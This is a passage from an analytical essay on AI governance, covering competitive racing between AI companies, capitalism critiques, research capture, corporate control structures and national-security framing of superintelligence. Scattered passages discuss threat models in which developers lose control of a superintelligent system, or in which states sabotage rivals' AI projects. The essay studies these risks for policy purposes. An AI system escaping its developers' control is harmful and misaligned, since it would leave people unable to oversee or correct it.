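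The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profit a firm gives up by pacing. Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit growth by 2 per period and its rival's progress lowers it by 1, and that safety advances at half speed. If both firms pace, each gives up growth of 0.5. A firm that paces alone gives up 1. If the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety, the three cases are these:

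| Rate of disaster per period when AI is ahead of safety | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race | Pacing costs each firm more than the safety is worth to it, even if both pace |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both may race or both may pace | Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to pace against a rival that always races |
| Above 1 | Pacing can last, and a permanent race can't | Slowing down pays even against a rival that never does |

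In the middle case, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing on, but slowing down is worthwhile if the rival would respond by slowing down too. The threat of a renewed race can then keep both firms at the slower pace without government involvement.

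Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms have less growth to give up. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed in the example, the two thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps if the risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. But if AI is already far ahead, the leader may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

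Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favor letting outside evaluators track what companies develop internally. Such information can increase risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams that learn they are close cut their precautions to win a single contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms instead use it to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace, while they can still respond.

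The model leaves out new competitors and disagreement about the danger. A third company that thought disaster very unlikely could spoil an arrangement that suited the other two. Coordination failure also doesn't explain racing in the low-risk case, where both firms race because they prefer to. People outside the companies lose in that case, because the firms count a disaster only as an end to their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also considered the harm to society.

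### Owners, investors and profit

Critics of capitalism ask why racing is so profitable and who profits from it. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), the *Jacobin* cover story that made a socialist case for worrying about extinction, emphasizes the role of investors. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organizations with a mission. Google then bought DeepMind, and the other two took billions of dollars from large technology companies. One developer told Lovely that laboratory leaders seek profit mainly to raise funds, but that investors then press them for more profit. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it raised their salaries and share awards.

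Competition for customers adds to the pressure. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release and then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff, who had called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions.

Lovely's most striking example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose legal duty was to humanity instead of investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered a job to every employee, and the vast majority threatened to accept unless Altman returned. The dismissal had also disrupted a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Within a week Altman was back and most of the board members who had dismissed him were gone. Later reporting suggested that the board had acted mainly out of distrust of Altman, so this wasn't a clear case of investors overruling a safety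 decision. But a board that did want to stop a dangerous project could expect similar resistance.

Some people gain from the race. Microsoft's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in the year after ChatGPT's release, and its shareholders had little reason to feel trapped. The word "Moloch" leaves such people out. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) objects to it in a blog post about why people who fear AGI avoid the subject of capitalism. He was responding to an interview in which Max Tegmark said Moloch was tricking people into building dangerous AI. Carrigan thinks Tegmark was mostly describing competition between capitalist firms, and finds it odd that a self-consciously rational scientist should explain this with a demon before considering economics. Alexander meant the demon as a metaphor for a system that nobody controls, but it still draws attention away from owners who could make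 different decisions.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders develop this idea in their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Schneier and Sanders also attribute the race to these incentives, arguing that nothing about AI requires companies to keep training new models on the largest possible scale.

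Some critics who blame capitalism for the race don't want to slow AI down. They would rather make companies pay for their energy use and environmental damage, tax their profits, enforce antitrust law and give corporations a duty to people other than shareholders. Yet one of their reasons for not slowing down is a coordination argument, that Chinese developers' success with freely available models makes any promise to scale back deployment futile.

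### How both accounts can be true

In the coordination account, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The capitalist account explains the payoffs. Racing alone is worth 5 because investors and customers reward the leader, and falling behind is worth only 1 because they abandon a company that lags. Quartz reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined the two ideas in a January 2026 essay that described the trillions of dollars at stake as the "trap".

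If ownership and law shape the payoffs, changing them can also change a company's incentive to race. Suppose a tax cut the payoff for racing ahead from 5 to 3. A company would then slow down if it expected its rival to do the same, but it would still race against a rival that raced. If public funding also raised the payoff for falling behind from 1 to 3, slowing down would be better whatever the rival did, and the companies would not need an agreement. Someone who accepts the coordination account could support both measures, while an enforceable agreement could appeal to someone who blames capitalism.

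But the accounts aren't interchangeable, because the table treats each company as one person. It leaves out the chipmaker that sells more when both companies race, and members of the public who never agreed to the risk. Nintil, who defends markets, comes close to the capitalist account when he discusses sweatshops. He writes that if the owners don't much care about their workers' safety, poor conditions reflect what the owners want and aren't a coordination problem. Similarly, an AI executive who would race even if every rival stopped doesn't face a coordination problem.

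### Whether public ownership would end the race

The clearest disagreement is over what would happen if the public owned the AI companies. If private profit drives the race, public ownership should end it or at least slow it considerably. But if developers race because they can't make binding agreements with their rivals, the race could continue under any owner.

The Soviet biological weapons program is strong evidence for the coordination-failure view, because it grew without shareholders who could profit from it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States had given up its own offensive program in 1969, but Soviet officials suspected that it was continuing in secret, which is the kind of doubt that makes pacing hard in Fudenberg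 and Koh's model. The nuclear arms race was also a contest between governments. More recently, Russia and Ukraine each went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a consultant's working paper. However, countries already at war are a poor guide to how public laboratories would behave in peacetime.

On the other side, some laboratories became more commercial as they took investors' money. A government also has reasons for caution that a company lacks. A company that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages, while a government has to deal with the unemployment. Schneier and Sanders offer Switzerland's Apertus as an example of a different approach. Public institutions built this model with licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower, without having to make a profit. But Apertus isn't a frontier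 model, so although it is evidence that a public developer can stay out of the race, it isn't evidence that one would hold back if it had a chance of winning.

How much public ownership would reduce racing depends largely on the number of owners. If one public body owned every leading American laboratory, it would have no reason to race them against each other, and investors could no longer press them for quick returns. Public laboratories with separate owners might still compete for budgets and prestige. Neither arrangement would remove foreign rivals. Private profit therefore seems to explain much of the current race's speed and much of the resistance to slowing it, but a race can begin and continue without a profit motive.

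### The "Pacing the Frontier" proposal

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that makes almost exactly the coordination argument. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control, and that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such research. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and the letter does not commit any company to one.

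The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It had 1,386 by mid-September. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

In September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention could mainly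 protect the companies already in the lead.

The coordination account predicts much of this, since people who feel trapped in a race would ask for a way to stop together, and rivals could sign the same request. The capitalist account predicts that companies will welcome a slowdown in principle but resist any version that threatens their lead or profits. By late September the proposal had many supporters, but the companies had reached no agreement to slow down. That fits both predictions, because signing a letter commits a company to very little. A harder test would be whether the companies let outsiders inspect their unreleased models and accept limits that are as strict for the leaders as for smaller rivals.

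Public support could still matter even though it binds nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk to the firms' own profits is in the middle range, each firm races because it expects the other to race, so a credible statement by rival chief executives could help them change course. When that risk is lower, the firms will race whatever their leaders say, unless someone makes them take into account the danger to everyone else.

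## Whether to work with AI companies or against them

People who want an AI company to consider the danger to others can join it and argue for caution, or press it from outside through research, campaigns and law. People in AI safety have more often joined, while structural critics have more often stayed out and doubt that anyone who depends on a company can judge it freely.

### The case for joining

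The simplest reason to join an AI company is to learn what its models can do. Companies keep their most capable models to themselves before release, so employees may see a dangerous ability months before anyone else does. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's, but even they concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems.

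A careful company can also set norms. If a leading developer tests its models thoroughly and still sells them, rivals find it harder to call such tests impractical, and legislators can require all developers to run them. And if every cautious engineer refused to work on advanced AI, companies would hire less cautious ones.

The argument about less cautious replacements holds only if insiders reduce the danger more than they speed up the work. Suppose safety staff halve the chance that a new model causes a disaster, from 2% to 1%, but also make the models more reliable and the company more respectable, so that it releases three models in the time it would have taken to release one. The risk over that period then rises from 2% to about 3%. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru similarly argued that effective altruism's influence on AI research was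 creating a race to spread harmful systems.

### How money shapes research

Capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over the people who study it that their work serves the industry. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that AI research was captured because universities that wanted to work on modern AI needed data and computing power that a few companies controlled. Whittaker, who once led a research group at Google, compares this with the Cold War, when the American military influenced what academics studied and punished some who dissented.

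A company can influence research without asking anyone to lie. It can decline to fund a question, withhold the data needed to answer it, or insist on approving what its employees publish. In passages that the sociologist Casilli shared on a mailing list, Whittaker adds that companies fund and promote their "weakest critics", often AI ethics institutions that take the industry's present form for granted. Companies also favor "bias bounties", which reward people for finding bias in software. Whittaker objects that these treat discrimination as a fault in the code and leave elite engineers to judge it. Whittaker's first remedy is for scholars to be open about the compromises in their work. This is a modest response to the problem, because openness doesn't give scholars data or computing power.

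The tobacco industry is the best-documented example of capture. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with health researchers. By 1986 their research council had funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A biologist could take the money, do honest work on the basic science of cancer, and still help the industry look responsible.

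Abdalla and Abdalla examined the careers of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see how much AI researchers depend on technology companies. They counted someone as working on AI ethics if that person had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. Their percentages cover only professors whose funding they could establish.

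| | AI ethics | AI | All computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding from a large technology company | 58% (19 of 33) | 58% (48 of 83) | 52% (77 of 149) |
| Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding | 97% (32 of 33) | 88% (75 of 85) | 84% (125 of 148) |

The 97% figure is less alarming than it looks, because an internship many years earlier counts as a tie. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify another 16 ethics researchers, so the share of all 49 with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI professors to have received company money directly. This suggests that the whole field depends on the companies, and is no evidence that the companies singled out their critics for funding.

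Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research. Litigation exposed the tobacco industry's motives, but no comparable documents exist for AI. They acknowledge that four elite universities are not typical, and that technology has done more good than tobacco. Their figures also can't establish that funded professors reached conclusions friendlier to the companies, which would require a comparison with similar researchers who took no company money. The best direct evidence of influence is leaked documents showing that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

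Salaries may matter as much as grants. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations and ten years' experience. Universities are therefore losing many of the people best able to check the companies' claims.

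### Funding in both fields

AI ethics does poorly by its own standard. Its main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency took money from Google in each of its first three years, and from Microsoft and Facebook in two of them. Companies also founded the Partnership on AI, which brought in universities and charities to work on good practice. Access Now, a human rights organization, left because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes. The AI Now Institute has refused corporate money since mid-2022. It still needs donors, though it says none dictates its findings.

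AI safety has relied more on philanthropists. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community held together by online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes a job building language models, and spends free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Most of the people who advise such a student may share the same assumptions, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

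The community has also had a few very large donors. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* notes that Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, made AI safety a priority in 2016. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now serving 25 years for fraud, funded many more projects through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

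Researchers funded by philanthropy don't need a company's approval, but grant-makers have convictions too. A researcher who concluded that AI posed no existential risk might find it hard to get another grant from a donor who gives because of that risk. Ahmed and colleagues' account doesn't show that the community's beliefs are false. The concentration of funding may also be easing. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay that raises concerns about this concentration, notes that governments and older foundations have begun to fund the same work.

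But philanthropic money may soon depend on the companies too. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of this goes to AI safety, the field's budget will rise and fall with the share price of a company it is supposed to scrutinize.

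### Gebru's dismissal and the safety resignations

In 2020 Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in an email to an internal list for women she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". According to a WIRED article excerpted by the University of Pittsburgh, a manager rejected the conditions and said her employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

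Emily Bender, a co-author of the paper and a tenured professor, was free to discuss it with a journalist, but she asked that the remaining authors stay anonymous because they feared repercussions. Gebru later told an audience at MIT Sloan that when companies censor research, what they publish becomes "more like propaganda". She set up an independent institute instead of moving to a university, having found gatekeeping and harassment in academia too.

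Most prominent safety researchers who left AI companies did so by choice. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. A year later Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. That September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

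Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Because the warnings were similar, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to timing. By September most Americans had turned against data centers and were more willing to listen.

Several Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This is good evidence that being paid by an AI company doesn't always stop people from criticizing it. A structural critic could reply that predictions about future machines harm a company less than Gebru's paper did, since she was criticizing a technology Google was already building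 into its products. The cases involve different companies and years, so comparing them can't show whether the subject of the criticism explains the different outcomes.

They also provide little evidence about whether leaving works. OpenAI kept releasing more powerful models after Leike resigned. Coxon's post prompted Senator Ted Cruz to call the risk "scary as hell", but Sanders and Casar had announced their proposed ban on superintelligence days earlier, so the resignation can't have prompted their proposal.

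### Whether a company can bind itself

Insiders would have more influence if a company's structure let cautious people stop a profitable project. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a guest report for the AI Now Institute, compares three structures. Google is a conventional corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a business with capped profits, and then turned that business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has a separate trust that elects directors.

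Public benefit status mainly gives directors permission to accept less profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more room to refuse. But they have wide discretion over what counts as a benefit. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against public benefit.

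OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within a week because Microsoft and most of the staff opposed the decision. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, connects the episode with "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak law.

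Outsiders later helped keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, which its structure alone had not ensured. Weiss (2026) recounts in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that in April 2025, AI researchers and others, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block OpenAI's plan to restructure. The next month, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The nonprofit still appoints the board of the public benefit corporation that OpenAI created in October 2025, though after 2023 the nonprofit's directors may hesitate to use their power.

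Outsiders seldom have two attorneys general to appeal to, and companies can outspend them. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written from the safety side, cites a finding that two-thirds of the meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to withstand financial pressure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes it as five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of the board. By early October 2026 the Trust elected four of the seven directors, although one of those seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user loops. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement governing the Trust is not public.

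On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under the share structure described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), outside investors would have almost no say. The Trust would elect most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven founders would carry 50.1% of the vote. That would last until fewer than three of them had remained in that company for 90 days.

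This arrangement protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it does much less to restrain the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Employees who own stock may side with the founders when caution threatens its value, judging by OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

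Voting control doesn't free a company from its financial obligations, either. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026) reports that it has also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic paused development and lost customers, most of those payments would presumably still be due, and even directors who didn't care about the share price would have to find the money.

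Lévesque concludes that all three companies resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. That is slightly too strong, since Anthropic accepted a costly dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But its executives led that dispute, so it isn't evidence that the Trust can overrule them. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the report, Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' missions further but give campaigners new tools in shareholder activism and securities law. At Anthropic, the founders' majority would make shareholder votes largely symbolic, but a lawsuit over misleading statements to investors could be a more serious threat.

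### What insiders prevent

Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without their safety and ethics staff. A researcher might persuade managers to delay a dangerous model, but the same researcher's presence might reassure regulators who would otherwise have stepped in. In both cases, the public sees only that nothing happened. Resignations are a biased sample of staff experience, because people who think they are succeeding have less reason to leave.

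On the available evidence, insiders have been most useful as witnesses. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no concrete plan was stronger evidence because he worked there. There is much weaker evidence that insiders can stop a profitable project against the owners' wishes, and the clearest attempt, at OpenAI in 2023, failed. Someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI company could reasonably ask whether they can afford to quit and whether the company lets employees publish unwelcome findings.

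It would help if companies disclosed how often safety staff asked for a delay and what happened next, and if researchers compared what professors study before and after they accept a company's grant. Abdalla and Abdalla also want laws that force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Such laws would weaken one of the best reasons for joining a company, because a researcher would no longer need its permission to find out what its models can do.

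## National security framing and its critics

Governments can demand access to AI models or control over them in the name of national security. Supporters say a technology that can decide wars is too dangerous to leave to companies. Critics in both AI ethics and AI safety fear that talk of national survival will excuse careless testing, secrecy and a race with China.

### Securitization theory

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, leading members of the Copenhagen School of international relations, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority claims that something valuable, the "referent object", faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts the claim, it will tolerate measures that the normal rules forbid, such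 as detention without trial. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted by Stritzel (2007), makes this acceptance part of securitization itself, so a claim that the audience rejects is only an attempt at securitization.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the theory with a coal plant near a border. Its smoke kills ten people a year in the neighboring country, but few people would expect that country to bomb the plant. If a missile from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a realistic option. The number of deaths can't explain the difference, because the smoke kills more people.

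Securitization theory describes how people come to treat something as a security matter, and leaves open whether the threat is real. But its founders were wary of the process. According to E-International Relations, they regarded security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and alternatives.

The theory fits *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The table draws on two of its chapters, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*.

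| Part of the theory | In Aschenbrenner's essays |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Aschenbrenner, writing as a former insider |
| Referent object | The "free world", led by the United States |
| Threat | China or another authoritarian state building superintelligence first |
| Audience | American officials, and AI researchers who ignore national security |
| Exceptional measures | A government-led project that merges the leading laboratories and spends trillions of dollars |

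*Against Aschenbrenner* objects mainly to treating the nation, rather than humanity, as the thing to be protected. Aschenbrenner's essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Such counts are crude, but the choice has practical consequences. The critique relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that they usually failed when each saw the problem as a threat to its own survival, because each then sought superiority over the others. They did better on the ozone layer and biological weapons, where the idea of a common danger had more influence.

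By this definition, Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is also an attempt at securitization, because it presents superintelligence as a threat to humanity's survival and calls for exceptional measures such as 20-year prison sentences. Someone who objects to all securitization would also have to oppose the ban, whereas Sears's findings are evidence only against treating the nation as the thing to protect.

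### The case for state control

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If billions of automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive. Such a lead might even let a country find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons.

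China could close such a gap by theft. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Aschenbrenner thinks American laboratories are so poorly protected that China could easily steal their weights or methods. He doubts that a startup could defend itself against a foreign state's spies, or that its chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world.

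Aschenbrenner also presents winning the race to superintelligence as the safest course, because a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months at a dangerous point, which a two-month lead would not allow. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other could respond.

The case for a state role in preventing misuse depends less on a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite its limited expertise. A similar group guided by an AI system might make a far deadlier biological weapon. Governments have means of prevention that companies lack. They can trace advanced chips as they trace uranium, stop smuggling, and share intelligence with allies.

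Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily spot its data centers and that China would not wait for an American superintelligence to decide its fate. They expect a standoff instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt at dominance, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. To make this less dangerous, they want governments to build data centers far from cities and to tell one another beforehand how they would respond to sabotage.

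The arguments about theft and misuse are the most persuasive part of the security case because they hold even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Acting on them would also require few exceptional measures, since governments already guard weapons designs and restrict access to dangerous chemicals without suspending normal politics.

### Lower standards for military systems

The leading critique from AI ethics is that AI companies and safety organizations make the military less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr held that experts should measure a risk but society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year, roughly the risk people accept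 in everyday life.

Engineers turn such limits into requirements for specific equipment. Under one common scale, a safety system at the strictest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Its makers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use the term but omit most of what a safety case requires. A company may promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or saying how unlikely it must be. It may also test a model's general abilities instead of its safety for a particular use, although regulators would not certify an airplane by testing vehicles in general.

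Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and blame it partly on talk of an arms race and of existential risk. If losing to China is the greatest danger, delaying a military system to test it seems reckless. Their most troubling examples come from the war in Gaza, where the Israeli military used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Another program estimated the number of civilians in an area from the phones connected to nearby cell towers, so it missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none.

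These are strong reasons to demand better tests, but they don't show that fear of extinction lowered the standards. Israel was fighting a war rather than racing China to superintelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West also quote Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety," but Vance was rejecting the safety researchers' warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want a strict limit on risk, citing the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

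Starr's limit could support the people Khlaaf and Myers West criticize. Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction at above 10% within a decade, or about 1% a year. For each person, that is roughly 100 times the risk Starr would have allowed from nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that Hubinger's figure is a guess that no engineer can verify. That is true, but regulators would not let a reactor operate if its engineers could not estimate its risk to within a factor of 100.

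AI models' recent results in mathematics contradict the paper's claim that current models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The argument for testing each military use separately remains sound, however, because a model that can prove new theorems may still mistranslate a phone call.

### Secrecy and dissent

Companies hide how they build their models, and armed forces classify how they use them. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that this combined secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a system works. The public would have even less chance to object to a secret superintelligence project. Aschenbrenner fears what a dictator could do with automated police and mass surveillance. But an elected government's project would produce the same tools, and people in heavily policed neighborhoods already distrust officials who promise to use such tools responsibly.

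Secrecy would also affect the researchers. A project that feared spies would have to watch its own staff, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Secrecy could also put dissenters at risk. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb.

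Companies can also use the language of security for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what large AI companies told the American government when it asked for advice on AI policy. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favoring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. Once officials believe that the country's survival depends on leading in AI, even a rule that delays a company by a few weeks can look like helping China.

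### Safety researchers against racing

Many safety researchers reject the race to superintelligence as firmly as AI ethics critics do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's main assumptions, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that governments know it, and argues that these make racing disastrous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack first. The leader would lose its advantage if the rival's spies could steal the technology, and the rival would be more tempted to attack if they couldn't. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic for its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

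Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a race undermines the safety research meant to make it survivable. Evaluations, for example, help little if a government feels unable to stop when a model fails them. They also doubt that a small lead would bring dominance, because a rival slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, more likely to end in war.

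The disagreement with Aschenbrenner depends partly on how much a state gains by winning the race. Katzke and Futerman describe a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back than race as long as its rival also holds back. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9.

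Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less pessimistic about winning. They assign a payoff of 3 to a state that races alone, 3 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back alone. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival might race. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is enough to produce this result. Their case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a state can influence what its rival does.

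Inspections could reduce the incentive to race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If the officials think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, they won't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to support a similar conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

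The hardest question for this side is whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI, which would help inspectors. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build dangerous systems without huge data centers. They use this point against the sabotage plan, which would then have no obvious target, but inspectors would also have less to find. Sabotage could also start a nuclear war if a government bombed a building because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there.

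Belief in the race may also help create it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found no good evidence that China was racing toward AGI. An American crash program could have prompted it to start. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes this as the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for attack and everyone ends up less secure. Still, calling the whole competition an arms race is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to avoid the term because AI has so many civilian uses, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

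### Sanders's panel with Chinese researchers

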